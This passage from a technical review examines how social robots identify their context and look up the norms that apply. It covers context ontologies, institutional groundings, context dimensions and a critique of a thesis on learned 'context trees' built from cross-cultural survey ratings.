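Even a perfect place recogniser could not distinguish a lesson from a rehearsal in the same classroom. *In which context are we interacting?* (Vigné, Sarthou and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bob, a drama teacher, and his student Alice. During the lesson, Alice may have to address Bob formally. When they act in a play, they might be friends or enemies, and the teacher-student hierarchy disappears.

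Vigné and colleagues represent these contexts in an ontology, a formal description of classes of things, the individuals that belong to them, and the relations between individuals. A "global context" can have an environmental part (location, objects and physical conditions such as light), an activity part and a social part. The social part contains people's roles and could also contain social rules, though the example includes only roles.

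The ontology distinguishes between being involved in a context and being active in it. Everyone at a location where a context exists is involved in that context. When Bob steps onto the stage, he is involved in the theatre context, and also in the classroom context because the stage is inside the classroom. But he is active in only one of them. ("Active" here describes a person's current context, not a norm whose activation condition is met.) A program called the Context Reasoner works out which one it is whenever the stored information about a person changes:

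1. It discards every context whose activity does not match what the person is doing.
2. If several contexts remain, it discards those whose roles do not match the person's role.
3. If there are still several, it picks the one with the most precise location.

The program never rules out a context just because information is missing. If it has ruled out every context, it creates a new one from the person's location and activity.

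In a simulated run, Bob walked onto the stage while teaching, and the reasoner kept him in the classroom context. When he began to act, it moved him to the theatre context. The simulation then deleted the information about his activity, and the reasoner left him in the theatre context because the stage is a more precise location than the classroom. When he stepped off the stage, it returned him to the classroom context.

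The result after the deletion was correct only because Bob happened to be acting. If the robot lost track of his activity while he was teaching from the stage, the same procedure would put him in the theatre context and the robot would treat a lesson as a play, unless it also knew that his current role was teacher. The run also depends on other programs to recognise teaching and acting, and on somebody having already entered the two contexts in the ontology. Vigné and colleagues list removing the second dependency as future work.

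### When one thing counts as another

An object's meaning can also change with the context. Bob's pen is a pen during the lesson and a magic wand during the play. The ontology represents this with an extra entry that links the pen, its meaning as a wand and the theatre context.

The philosopher John Searle described the general pattern with "counts as" rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". *Governing Governance* (2017), a formal study of institutions, uses his distinction between brute facts, which are independent of any institution, and institutional facts, which exist only under an institution's rules. One institutional fact can also count as another. In a household, a person whom the owner lets in might count as a guest, and the room where a guest sleeps might count as a private room. A norm against entering private rooms can then stay the same when the guest changes rooms or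 the family moves house.

*Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) divides a robot's social knowledge into institutions, domains and groundings. An institution is a set of roles, actions, artifacts and norms, none of which refers to a particular person or thing. Football, for instance, has the role of goalkeeper, the action of attacking, a ball, and a norm that players should attack the opposite goal. A domain describes the agents, objects and behaviours in the actual surroundings, and which agent can perform which behaviour with which object. A grounding connects an institution to a domain. If some children decide to play football in a meadow, two trees count as goalposts, Tom counts as the goalkeeper, and the meadow counts as the field, although a place recogniser would still label it a meadow.

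A grounding is admissible if each role has the right number of agents and each agent can do what the role requires. Tomic and colleagues also check whether a sequence of events follows the norms. In their trading example, a robot called Nao gives cash to Sally, who should hand over a battery. The sequence satisfies the norms of trading if she does, but not if she returns the cash instead, because the grounding specifies the battery as the goods.

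Tomic and colleagues also tried the framework on real robots with a children's game. A runner has to go to each letter on the floor and say a word that begins with it while a catcher chases the runner. The grounding made one robot the runner because it could drive to the letters, and the other the catcher because it could only follow somebody. To let a child play the runner, the researchers changed the role assignment but not the norms.

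This makes norms easy to reuse, but the robot still has to find out which institution applies. In the experiment, people supplied both the institution and the grounding. Tomic and colleagues list recognizing institutions as a separate problem. Their example is two people with a ball, who could be playing football, basketball or tennis. A robot that chose the wrong game would apply the wrong norms.

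### Context as a set of dimensions

A knowledge base can also describe a context by its values on several dimensions, without naming the combination. *Adding Context to Knowledge and Action Bases* (Calvanese, Ceylan and colleagues, 2014) develops this approach for business software. Each dimension has a tree of values that runs from general to specific, and a context assigns exactly one value to each dimension. In the paper's online shop example, "winter holiday" lies below "peak season", which lies below "any season". Everything that holds in peak season therefore also holds in the winter holiday.

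The general statements in the knowledge base are conditional on these values. For example, the worker who wraps an order normally must not also be its quality controller, but in peak season, or when the company wants to save on labour, wrappers do act as quality controllers. Separate rules describe how the context changes. Each rule tests the stored data and the current context, then sets new values for some dimensions and leaves the others unchanged.

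For a household robot, one dimension could be place, with "bathroom" below "upstairs" and "upstairs" below "home". Another could be danger, with "fire" and "flood" below "emergency". A norm for emergencies would apply to both without naming either. If the smoke alarm sounds while the robot is in the bathroom, a rule changes the danger value to "fire" and leaves the place value unchanged. A hospital bathroom cannot lie below both "hospital" and "private room" in the same tree, so privacy needs its own dimension.

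An explicit model of context change lets a program check the rules before anyone uses them. Calvanese and colleagues give the example of checking that every order placed in peak season is eventually delivered, however the context changes. No procedure can decide such questions in general, but they prove that one can if there is a limit on the number of distinct data values that can appear in any run of the system.

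The model's treatment of contradictions would not work for a robot, which cannot rule out a fire just because the alarm makes its stored facts inconsistent. Suppose the shop's data list Ana as both a wrapper and a quality controller during peak season. When the season returns to normal, the two entries contradict each other, and the model excludes the resulting state as if it could not occur. Calvanese and colleagues call this approach simplistic, and especially problematic when a change of context alone causes the contradiction.

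### A game inside a school

People are often in several contexts at once. Tomic and colleagues note that children playing a game at school must still follow the school's norms, but they leave the relation between institutions to ongoing work. Their definition of a grounding gives each agent a single role, so a child who is both a pupil and a runner needs a separate grounding for each institution.

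Suppose the children play the letter game in the school library. The game obliges the runner to say words aloud, and the library forbids it. The approaches would handle this differently:

- Vigné and colleagues' reasoner gives each person one current context. If it picks the game and the robot takes its norms only from there, the robot ignores the library's rule.
- With Jackson and colleagues' constraints, a robot that had both norms and recognised both contexts would find no plan. The unsatisfiable core would identify the clash, but the planner has no priorities with which to resolve it.
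- With context dimensions, the place can be "library" while the activity is "game". A designer can write a norm for this combination, but has to anticipate it.

The knowledge base needs to record which outer norms an inner context suspends. The school's norms should continue during the game, but Alice's duty to address Bob formally should lapse during the play, even though the classroom context still exists around them. If the robot simply collected the norms of every context a person is involved in, it would wrongly keep that duty. None of these systems records such suspensions in its published examples.

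### Newer ontologies and ready-made contexts

Later work has extended what a knowledge base can describe, often without addressing how the robot recognises a social context. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) presents OntoBOT, an ontology for service robots. It defines the environment as the physical context, such as objects, furniture and appliances, and links what a robot can do with them to executable actions. This could help check whether a robot can perform a role, but representing a norm about guests would also require social concepts.

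*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) deals with norms that people state in words. It uses NextKB, a large general ontology that divides knowledge into nested subsets called microtheories. A microtheory can hold one person's beliefs, so a program can reason from that person's norms without mixing them with anyone else's. But even if speech recognition transcribes a person's words perfectly, they may not settle how far a norm extends. If Karli says "do not share my medical records", a program can only estimate whether she would object to her mother seeing her prescriptions.

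Some recent projects give a language model the context as text. *RobotEQ* (2026) has one document of norms for each robot role, such as teaching assistant. A language model drafts the document, experts revise it, and the system inserts it into the robot model's prompt. The document covers topics from physical contact to privacy, but the robot cannot tell from its role alone whether the class is taking an exam or having a break.

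*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the model a prompt that lists the rooms, the places to wait by each door and the household rules, which stay the same all week. A model may do well by following the listed rules or by relying on what it already knows about how people live. To separate the two, the benchmark includes 11 episodes in two versions, the original and one with the relevant house rules reversed.

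## How does a context tree find the active norms?

Once a robot has established some facts about its surroundings, it has to look up the norms that go with them. Krishnamoorthy does this with a context tree, which is a kind of decision tree. A decision tree consists of nodes, some of which hold a test, such as "Is it raining?", with a branch for each answer. A program starts at the root, the node at the top, and follows the branch that matches each answer until it reaches a leaf, a node without a test, which holds the result, such as "Take an umbrella."

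Because each answer determines the next question, the program can skip questions that no longer matter. For example, a robot that checks its location first may then ask about food allergies in the kitchen, but has no reason to in the bathroom.

Engineers can draw a decision tree by hand or have a learning algorithm build one from examples. The examples for the context tree came from an online survey in *Perceptions of domestic robots’ normative behavior across cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019). People in China and the United States rated the priority of each class of norms in household scenarios from 1 to 7. The learning algorithm chooses tests that separate scenarios with different ratings. Each leaf stores a predicted priority for each class of norms, calculated as the average rating for that class across the scenarios that reached the leaf.

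### From scenarios to nodes

Krishnamoorthy first writes each scenario as a long logical formula. Checking the robot's observations against every formula in turn would be slow, but many formulae share parts, so the method counts how often each part occurs. A part whose frequency exceeds a threshold becomes its own node, while rarer parts stay chained together in one node. The designer tunes the threshold by trial and error for each application.

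Suppose the knowledge base contains four scenarios:

- *owner and guest talking ∧ kitchen ∧ pan smoking*
- *owner and guest talking ∧ kitchen ∧ dishes dirty*
- *owner and guest talking ∧ hallway ∧ parcel there ∧ parcel heavy*
- *bedroom ∧ owner asleep ∧ phone ringing*

The conversation occurs three times, the kitchen twice and everything else once. With a threshold of one, the conversation and the kitchen each get their own node. With a threshold of two, only the conversation gets one, and the kitchen appears in two chained tests, once with the smoking pan and once with the dirty dishes. The heavy parcel in the hallway is a single chained test in both cases.

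Chaining reduces the number of nodes, but it makes gaps in the robot's observations a bigger problem. If the robot sees a parcel in the hallway but cannot judge its weight, it cannot answer the chained test. With a separate node for the parcel, it could still go one step further down the tree.

Krishnamoorthy argues that rare parts can stay chained because their information gain is low, meaning that testing them separately would do little to narrow down the norms. But frequency is only a rough guide to information gain. A part that occurs in every scenario doesn't distinguish any of them, while a child walking towards a lit stove may occur in only one scenario and still change what the robot should do.

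### The burning hallway

The thesis illustrates the finished structure with a small tree about a fire in a hallway:

- Is the hallway on fire?
  - Yes: is the owner in the hallway?
    - Yes: is the owner approaching the fire?
      - Yes: protect the owner from harm
      - No: put out the fire
    - No: put out the fire
  - No: are the robot and the owner both in the hallway?
    - Yes: accommodate the owner
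    - No: no norm

If there is a fire and the owner is walking towards it, the robot saves the owner. If the owner is in the hallway but not approaching the fire, or is somewhere else, the robot puts out the fire. If there is no fire and the robot is sharing the hallway with the owner, an "accommodation" norm becomes active, which presumably means making room for the owner. If there is no fire and they aren't sharing the hallway, the robot has no norm to follow.

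The tree is only an illustration, and a real one would need more tests. For example, an owner lying unconscious beside the flames is not approaching the fire, so this tree would have the robot fight the fire first.

### Norms stored above the leaves

In an ordinary decision tree, the program reads the result from a leaf. Krishnamoorthy also stores norms at the nodes along the way, based on the answers that lead to each node. When the robot reaches the question of whether the owner is in the hallway, it knows only that there is a fire, so the norm stored there is to put out the fire. If smoke blocks its camera, the robot can stop at this node and follow that norm. The node about sharing the hallway stores no norm, because at that point the robot knows only that there is no fire.

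These intermediate norms also help when the robot has to act before it has finished searching. A computer can evaluate a few dozen true-or-false tests almost instantly, so a time limit matters mainly when the robot has to move or wait to answer a test. For example, it may have to drive to the hallway to look for the owner, or wait to hear whether a guest replies.

In a tree learned from ratings, the values at an intermediate node are averages, which can hide a rare emergency. Suppose ten scenarios involve a fire in the hallway. In eight of them the owner is safe, and people rate putting out the fire 7 and protecting the owner 1. In the other two the owner is walking into the flames, and the ratings are 3 and 7. The node that all ten scenarios reach stores 6.2 for putting out the fire and 2.2 for protecting the owner. If a norm needs a priority of 5 to be active, a robot that cannot see through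 the smoke to check whether the owner is safe will use these averages and fight the fire without looking for the owner. The averages also depend on how many scenarios of each type were in the survey, which may not reflect how often such situations arise in a home.

Stopping at an unobservable node can also waste information. If the smoke detector is broken, the robot cannot answer the question at the root, so it stops there even if it can see that it is sharing the hallway with the owner. *Handling Missing Values when Applying Classification Models* (Saar-Tsechansky and Provost, 2007) compares other treatments. A program can fill in a likely value, or it can use a reduced model that needs only the facts it has. It can also follow every branch and weight the results by the share of training examples that took each branch, as the tree-learning program C4.5 does. C4.5's method uses any answers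 the robot has to tests further down the tree. If the robot has none, the method gives the same average that the context tree stores at the node.

Some alternatives to stopping would be more dangerous. Krishnamoorthy built the tree with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. According to *Decision Trees*, in the library's current documentation, a tree trained on complete data sends a case with a missing value down the branch that most training examples took. Most household scenarios presumably don't involve a fire, so a robot using this default with a broken smoke detector would proceed as if there were no fire.

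The reason a value is missing also matters. *Trinary Decision Trees for handling missing data* (2023) presents a design that did better than other trees when values were missing completely at random, especially if they were missing only when the tree was in use. It did worse than the others when the absence of a value carried information. Absence carries information in a fire, because a robot that suddenly cannot see the hallway has some reason to suspect smoke.

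### The search, step by step

The robot searches the tree again at every time step:

1. It observes its surroundings and updates the facts that the tests need.
2. It tests the formula at the current node, beginning with the root.
3. It descends along the branch that matches the answer. If it meets a value that the tree does not cover, it substitutes the most similar known value.
4. It stops when it reaches a leaf or an unobservable node, or when the time limit has passed.
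5. It reads off the norm priorities predicted for that point.
6. It resolves conflicts by keeping the norm with the higher priority.
7. It compares the remaining priorities with thresholds to obtain the set of active norms.

The active norms then determine which precomputed policy the robot uses to choose its next action.

Krishnamoorthy demonstrated the search in a simulated home built in the video game Minecraft. A robot is watching the kitchen when a fire starts on the stove and a child comes in. If the child approaches the fire, the robot leads the child out first. The norm to protect the child then lapses, but the robot sees that the stove is still burning, so it goes back and puts out the fire. If the child goes to the window instead, the robot deals with the fire first.

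Steps 6 and 7 seem to be in the wrong order. Under the thesis's definition, only active norms can conflict, but the search resolves conflicts before it determines which norms are active. The order makes no difference if every norm has the same threshold, but the thesis refers to a set of thresholds, which suggests that they can differ. Suppose a norm to stay quiet has priority 4 and threshold 5, and a conflicting norm to announce visitors has priority 3 and threshold 2. The robot drops the announcement norm because its priority is lower, then drops the quiet norm because its priority is below its threshold, so it follows neither. If it applied the thresholds first, it would announce the visitor.

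The search also simplifies deactivation. The norm record has separate activation and deactivation conditions, but here a norm is inactive whenever the search does not activate it. That works for the bathroom norm, which should hold exactly as long as somebody is in the bathroom. It works less well for the garage's duty to repair a car, which begins when the car arrives and lasts until somebody has repaired it. To keep such a norm active, the tree would need a test that covers what has happened since the car arrived.

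### The path as an explanation

The robot can save the path it took through the tree with little computation. Krishnamoorthy suggests that designers, vendors and investigators could analyse these paths later. Since the nodes refer to things people understand, a path is easy to turn into a sentence, such as "The robot put out the fire because the hallway was burning, the owner was in the hallway, and the owner was not approaching the fire."

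One of these reasons is unnecessary. If there is a fire and the owner is not approaching it, the tree gives the same result whether or not the owner is in the hallway. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that such redundancy is common. They call a path redundant if some of its conditions are enough to guarantee the result. In one published optimal sparse tree, a type designed to be small and readable, a path had five conditions when two were sufficient. In the published trees of this type that they checked, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant.

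Even the smallest possible tree can have paths with redundant conditions. Suppose an emergency norm applies if there is a fire, a flood or an injured person. Whatever the order of the tests, one path rules out two of these before finding the third. If the robot rules out a fire and a flood and then finds an injured person, its path contains three conditions, but the injury alone is enough for the norm to apply. Izza and colleagues provide algorithms that remove the redundant conditions in negligible time. Their results are about trees that sort cases into classes, while a context tree predicts numbers. But the same redundancy can arise once the thresholds have turned these numbers into a set of active norms.

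Even a shortened path leaves out information an investigator may need. The path ends before the robot resolves conflicts and applies thresholds, so an investigator who wants to know why the robot ignored a privacy norm also needs the priorities and the thresholds. The path also doesn't reveal sensor errors, because "The hallway was not on fire" looks the same in the log whether the detector was working or broken. An investigator who asks why protecting the owner ranks above putting out the fire can get only the average ratings from the tree, not people's reasons for them.

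### How much faster than a table?

Krishnamoorthy knew of no benchmark for such a system, so the performance study compares the tree with a table that lists all the scenarios. A program generated the scenarios by chaining propositions at random. The study plots memory use and average search time against the number of scenarios on logarithmic axes. More unbalanced trees were slower and used more memory, but the differences among the trees were small compared with their advantage over the table. The thesis concludes that the context tree is better than the table by orders of magnitude.

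A plain table is a weak baseline for search time, because a program that has to read it from the top takes longer in proportion to the number of scenarios. A programmer who needed a fast table would add a hash index, which uses the values in a row to calculate where that row is stored. This lets the program find an exact match in roughly the same time however long the table is. The tree would still have an advantage when facts are missing, because the index needs a value for every factor. The memory result is more convincing, since an index would only make the table larger.

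The thesis gives the search time as O(log n), where n is the number of nodes, so doubling the size of the tree adds only about one test to a search. This holds for a balanced tree, in which all leaves are at about the same depth. In a perfectly balanced tree with 1,048,575 nodes, reaching any leaf takes 19 tests. In the most lopsided tree of the same size, where every test splits off a single leaf, the longest search takes 524,287 tests. The scikit-learn documentation also gives a logarithmic search time for balanced trees, but says that trees "will not always be balanced". A context tree need not be balanced, because the learning algorithm chooses tests by how well they separate the ratings, and a test that picks out a few emergencies may do that best.

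The study varies the tree's balance and measures imbalance with a ratio ζ, the standard deviation of the tree's depth divided by the mean depth. If depth means the number of tests before each leaf, the hallway tree has three leaves at depth 2 and two at depth 3, so ζ is about 0.2. But a higher ζ doesn't always mean a slower search. The most lopsided tree with 1,024 leaves has a ζ of about 0.58 and takes 512 tests on average if the robot reaches every leaf equally often. If half the leaves are in a balanced subtree and the other half in a lopsided one, ζ rises to about 1.2, but the average falls to 134 tests. The small differences in search speed between trees with different ζ are therefore weak evidence that the search stays fast whatever the tree's shape.

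This may not matter much for a household robot. The survey data had 11 context factors. If each had four possible values, the robot could identify each factor's value with at most three yes-or-no tests, so the longest useful path would have only 33 tests.

### Are the norms correct?

The thesis reports speed and memory but not accuracy on scenarios that the learning algorithm had not seen. A basic test would have been to set aside a fifth of the rated scenarios, build the tree from the rest, and compare its predictions for the set-aside scenarios with people's ratings. The performance study cannot replace this test because nobody rated its random scenarios. The Minecraft demonstration used only four scenarios, two of them from the survey, and the simulator gave the robot facts about objects and people directly. We can therefore learn little from it about how well the intermediate norms work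 when a robot cannot see everything.

Such a test is important because decision trees have known weaknesses. According to scikit-learn, they tend to overfit when there are many features, fitting the peculiarities of the training examples and then doing badly on new cases. A small change in the data can also produce a completely different tree. If a family added a few ratings of its own, the robot might activate the same norms as before but give different explanations for them.

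Nobody appears to have published a later test or extension of the context tree. The closest successor, from the same research group, is *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which uses a small neural network to decide which norms are active. The network was trained on an expert's behaviour, so nobody had to rate the norms. In one simulation, a robot waiter has to reach the kitchen, serving guests who want something on the way and avoiding those who don't. The network takes in each guest's status and distance from the robot, and outputs a score for each norm.

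After training on 500 demonstrations, the robot's behaviour came close to the expert's. Time per training step grew linearly with the number of guests, but exponentially for three other methods of learning from demonstrations. Guo and colleagues did not include the context tree in the comparison, so it remains unknown whether the tree or their network predicts norms more accurately. Their network has no path of readable tests that an investigator could examine afterwards.

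## How are context factors ranked?

A context tree ranks context factors by the order in which the robot tests them. This order comes from survey ratings, so it depends on the survey's questions and on the learning algorithm's rule for picking tests.

### The survey behind the tree

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States and a similar platform, Wjx, in China. They kept 301 responses from the United States and 435 from China after removing those that were unfinished, rushed or inattentive. Each participant read 15 scenarios in which norms conflicted. Each scenario listed two or three things the robot could do, 39 in all, and each option represented one of ten norms: safety, consideration, privacy, security, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obedience to the owner's commands, accommodation, honesty and loyalty. Participants rated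 their agreement with each option separately, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so they could agree with two conflicting options.

The researchers also varied key words in the scenarios. In one, the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to a dish. The allergy is slight or severe, the guests are friends or family, and the owner or the robot serves the dish, which makes eight versions. Each participant read one version, picked at random, so if ratings differed between the slight and severe allergy versions, the wording is the likely cause.

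The table shows how the two countries differed in three scenarios. Its last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor (here, the country) accounts for after excluding the variation due to other factors.

| Scenario | Option and norm | US mean | Chinese mean | Effect of country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency while the owner is in the bathroom | Enter at once (safety) | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
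| | Knock first (privacy) | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Somebody asks the robot to judge an outfit | Judge honestly (honesty) | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| | Be tactful (consideration) | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| A guest may be allergic to the food | Interrupt and tell everyone (safety) | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| | Do nothing (compliance) | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |

In the bathroom scenario, Americans preferred the robot to enter at once, and Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock. The type of emergency had a larger effect than the country. People were more willing to let the robot enter at once during a fire than after a pipe burst, and this difference accounted for 10.3 per cent of the variation.

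The survey's rating for "knock first" is an imperfect measure of how highly people rank privacy. A robot could knock and then go in, so a high rating doesn't mean that it should wait outside. People also disagree about whether a knock protects privacy. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), some care-home residents were content for a robot to knock and enter, but another wanted it to ask permission.

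In the outfit scenario, Chinese participants rated tact at 5.63 and honesty at 4.20 when the robot was judging a friend of the owner. When it was judging a stranger, they rated tact at 4.47 and honesty at 5.61. Whether the person was a friend or a stranger accounted for 10.4 per cent of the variation in their ratings of tact and 20.0 per cent for honesty. It had no significant effect on the Americans' ratings.

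Both groups thought that the best response to the allergy was to tell only the owner, but Americans rejected doing nothing, while Chinese participants mildly supported it. Li and colleagues suggest that food allergies are less common in Asia and that people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may agree that safety outranks table manners and disagree about whether the guest is in danger. Some of the gap may also be due to age or gender, since the Americans were 40.6 years old on average and about half were women, whereas the Chinese participants were 30.9 on average and 64 per cent were women.

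### How the algorithm picks a factor

Krishnamoorthy based the tree on CART (classification and regression trees), a standard method from 1984. At each node, the algorithm tries every factor, splitting the scenarios into two groups by that factor's values. It then calculates each norm's mean priority in each group and measures how far the individual ratings lie from those means. The factor with the smallest total error becomes the test at that node, and the algorithm repeats the procedure within each group.

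The error within one group is

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)²

where yᵢⱼ is the priority of norm j in scenario i, and ȳⱼ is the mean priority of norm j in that group. The thesis prints this formula without the square, although the text around it describes a squared error. The square is essential because positive and negative distances from a mean always cancel out. Without it, L would be zero for every group, and the algorithm would have no basis for preferring one factor to another.

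A small example with invented ratings shows how the rule works:

| Scenario | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Danger, private room | 7 | 3 |
| Danger, public room | 7 | 1 |
| No danger, private room | 2 | 6 |
| No danger, public room | 2 | 2 |

Before any split, the mean rating is 4.5 for safety and 3 for privacy. Every safety rating is 2.5 away from the mean, so safety contributes 4 × 2.5² = 25 to the error. Privacy contributes 0 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 14, for a total of 39.

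Splitting on danger removes all the safety error, because both dangerous scenarios are rated 7 for safety and both safe ones 2. The privacy ratings still differ within each group, leaving an error of 2 + 8 = 10. Splitting on the privacy of the room doesn't reduce the safety error, which stays at 25 because each group contains one 7 and one 2. The privacy error is 5, for a total of 30. The tree tests danger first because that split leaves less total error.

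For the privacy norm alone, the room ranks above danger, because splitting on the room leaves an error of 5 and splitting on danger leaves an error of 10. Danger ranks higher overall because the safety ratings vary more, and squared error gives large variations more influence. A designer can therefore change the ranking of factors by adding or removing norms, without changing any ratings.

Real ratings also depend on which behaviour people are judging. *Mind Your Manners!* (2020), a dataset of judgements about robots in domestic scenes, correlates features of each scene with how appropriate people found each action. The distance to the nearest group of people affected ratings of vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. Whether the robot was facing the group strongly affected ratings of starting a conversation.

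### The ranking in the thesis

The top three levels of the tree learned from the survey's 11 context factors were:

- Is there danger?
  - Little or none: what is the robot's goal?
    - Cleaning: how many people are present?
    - Caring for people or serving someone's personal goal: how are the people present related?
  - Yes: where is it?
    - A private place, such as a bedroom or bathroom: is there an emergency?
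    - A place such as a hallway or sidewalk: what type of person or animal is there (an elderly person, a child, a beggar, a pet)?

Danger always ranks first, and it is the only factor with a fixed rank. The robot's goal comes second when there is little danger, and the location comes second when there is some. The number of people comes third if the robot is cleaning, but in other branches it may rank lower or not appear at all.

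In the Minecraft simulation, Krishnamoorthy set the robot's task and location as the top two factors by hand instead of using this order. He called this a heuristic to help the learning process. The simulation therefore cannot show whether the learned ranking works well.

The order of the tests matters when a robot has to stop early. If danger is at the root, the robot knows after one test whether there is a fire. If task and location come first, a robot that stops after two tests knows that it is monitoring the kitchen but has not yet checked the stove. A robot that can complete every test may reach the same result in either order. In the worked example, testing danger before the room leads to the same four priorities as testing the room first.

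### What a high rank means

A factor ranks high if it separates the sampled scenarios well, which doesn't mean it deserves more moral weight. Suppose the survey in the worked example had contained nine copies of each scenario without danger for every dangerous one, with the same ratings as before. Splitting on danger would then leave an error of 74, while splitting on the room would leave 54, so the room would rank first. People would care about danger as much as before, but a smaller share of the scenarios would be dangerous.

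The rule also gives a two-point error about efficiency the same weight as a two-point error about safety. A designer could give safety errors more weight, but how much more is a moral judgement that the survey data cannot supply.

A factor that never varies in the survey gets no rank. For example, whether the person in the bathroom has called the robot in should probably matter a great deal, but no split can use this factor if no scenario specifies it. Researchers choose factors based on what they count as context, so a survey that followed the narrowest definition in the review by Thompson and colleagues could not show that people's roles matter.

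In Li and colleagues' scenarios, participants also always imagine that they own the robot. *Understanding Social Appropriateness Perceptions in Secondary Users of Domestic Robots* (2026), listed on Mila's *Rachel Ruddy* page, describes a workshop with 90 students from Mexico about people who live with a robot they don't own. The researchers concluded that such people can differ from owners in what they find appropriate. The same scenarios might therefore produce a different ranking if the participants were guests or children.

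### How far to trust the ranking

The random wording in the survey supports comparisons within a scenario, but the tree also compares scenarios with each other, and the evidence for those comparisons is weaker. Li and colleagues report six of the 15 scenarios in detail, and no place appears in more than one of the six. The allergy scenario takes place in the dining room, the grocery order in the owner's office and the outfit question at a party. When ratings differ between the office and the party, the algorithm cannot separate the effect of the place from the effect of the question, so location may rank high mainly because it identifies the scenario.

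Many factors also varied in only a few scenarios. Allergy severity, for example, can improve predictions only for the scenario that involves an allergy. It is therefore unlikely to reach the top of a tree that covers all 15 scenarios, even though it could be the most important fact in a kitchen.

The missing ratings are a bigger problem. Fifteen scenarios and ten norms make 150 combinations, and the 39 options cover at most 39 of them. But the algorithm needs a priority for every norm in every scenario, and Krishnamoorthy does not explain in the thesis how he filled the gaps. If he gave unrated norms the lowest priority, a scenario without a safety option would look like one in which people thought safety unimportant. Of the six published scenarios, the three with a safety option are also the three in which somebody could get hurt. Danger might then come first partly because the researchers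 offered safety options where there was danger, whatever ratings people gave.

Because decision trees are unstable, a small change in the sample can also reverse the order of two closely ranked factors. In the worked example, with six copies of each scenario without danger, danger ranks first, leaving an error of 50 against 51.4 for the room. With seven copies, the room ranks first, leaving an error of 52.5 against 58 for danger. Krishnamoorthy could have checked the ranking's stability by drawing many random samples from the participants, growing a tree from each and counting how often danger came first, but the thesis reports no such check.

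Factors with many values have another advantage. CART in its original form can divide ten places into two groups in 511 ways, but a yes-or-no factor in only one. Some of those 511 divisions will fit the ratings well by chance. This casts some doubt on location's high rank, but not on danger's if the survey data recorded danger as present or absent.

Finally, averages can hide disagreement between groups. When the robot judges a friend's outfit, Chinese participants clearly prefer tact, while American participants, whose ratings did not depend on the relationship, clearly prefer honesty. If the two countries are weighted equally, both norms average about 4.8, so a robot using these averages would have almost no basis for choosing between them. Growing a separate tree for each country, or adding country as a context factor, would avoid this, but neither option appears in the thesis's account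 of the tree.

People within a country disagree too. In the bathroom scenario, the standard deviations of the ratings ranged from 1.77 to 2.00 on the seven-point scale. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, argue that averaging loses these differences, and adapt the method that streaming services use to recommend films. Their program learns a list of numbers for each person and another for each scene, and multiplies them entry by entry, so the same feature of a scene can affect one person's predicted rating more than another's. It then combines the result with a third list for the robot's action to predict that person's rating.

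Ozbey and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, one with 444 people who gave about 21 ratings each and one with 12 people who gave about 773 each. Adding the personal component consistently improved the predictions and their agreement with individual raters. This suggests that a robot could adapt to the people it lives with, but the method doesn't produce a ranking that people can read. The numbers it learns are unlabeled, so a family couldn't look up whether the robot's model of them gives more weight to danger or to guests.

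### Other ways to measure importance

Researchers can also rank factors by their effect sizes in the survey instead of their positions in a tree. An effect size is based on comparing ratings of versions that were randomly assigned to participants, so it doesn't depend on how many scenarios contain a fire. But it depends on which values the researchers compared. The difference between a fire and a burst pipe accounted for 10.3 per cent of the variation in one rating, and the difference between a fire and a dripping tap would probably have accounted for more. Each effect size also applies to only one option in one scenario, so the 39.0 per cent for country in the allergy scenario doesn't show that country generally matters more than danger.

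Permutation importance measures how much a trained model relies on a factor. A program shuffles that factor's values among the scenarios, leaves everything else unchanged, and records how much worse the predictions become. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, divide the credit for the model's performance among the factors. Each factor's value is the average improvement it brings when the factors are added to the model in every possible order.

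In the worked example, danger reduces the error by 29 points if the algorithm adds it first and by 30 if the algorithm adds it after the room, so its Shapley value is the average, 29.5. The table compares the measures, first for both norms together and then for privacy alone.

| Measure | Danger (both norms) | Room (both norms) | Danger (privacy only) | Room (privacy only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
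| Error removed by the first split | 29 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Average error after shuffling | 60 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 29.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

All three measures produce the same order here and reverse it when privacy is the only norm. Whichever measure is used, someone still has to decide which norms the ranking should serve.

The ranking methods differ more when factors overlap. The thesis treats danger and emergency as separate factors, although a fire is both. If "emergency" had the same values as "danger" in the worked example, the algorithm would use one and ignore the other, which would then look worthless both in the tree and after shuffling. The Shapley values would be 14.7 for each of them, about half of what danger had before, and 9.7 for the room. If the knowledge base had four names for the same danger, each would get 7.3 and rank below the room, which would have 9.8.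 A designer should therefore combine overlapping factors, or at least rank them as a group.

Permutation importance and Shapley values can also disagree in practice. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025) reports both for a model that predicts how human-like people find a robot from the way they talk to it. Both measures rank the complexity of people's syntax first and the number of words second. The Shapley-based measure ranks the ratio of disfluencies, such as hesitations, just above the number of disfluencies (15.57 against 15.34 per cent), while permutation importance ranks the number above the ratio (0.031 against 0.026). This difference means little because the ratio and the number describe much the same thing.

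### Rankings since 2025

A newer ranking of the context factors behind robot norms is hard to find, but several recent studies rank something related. The closest, *Transferring Expert Cognitive Models to Social Robots via Agentic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), uses logistic regression to model when a robot should step in during a group session. Each cue gets a coefficient, which is positive if the cue raises the predicted need to step in and negative if it lowers it.

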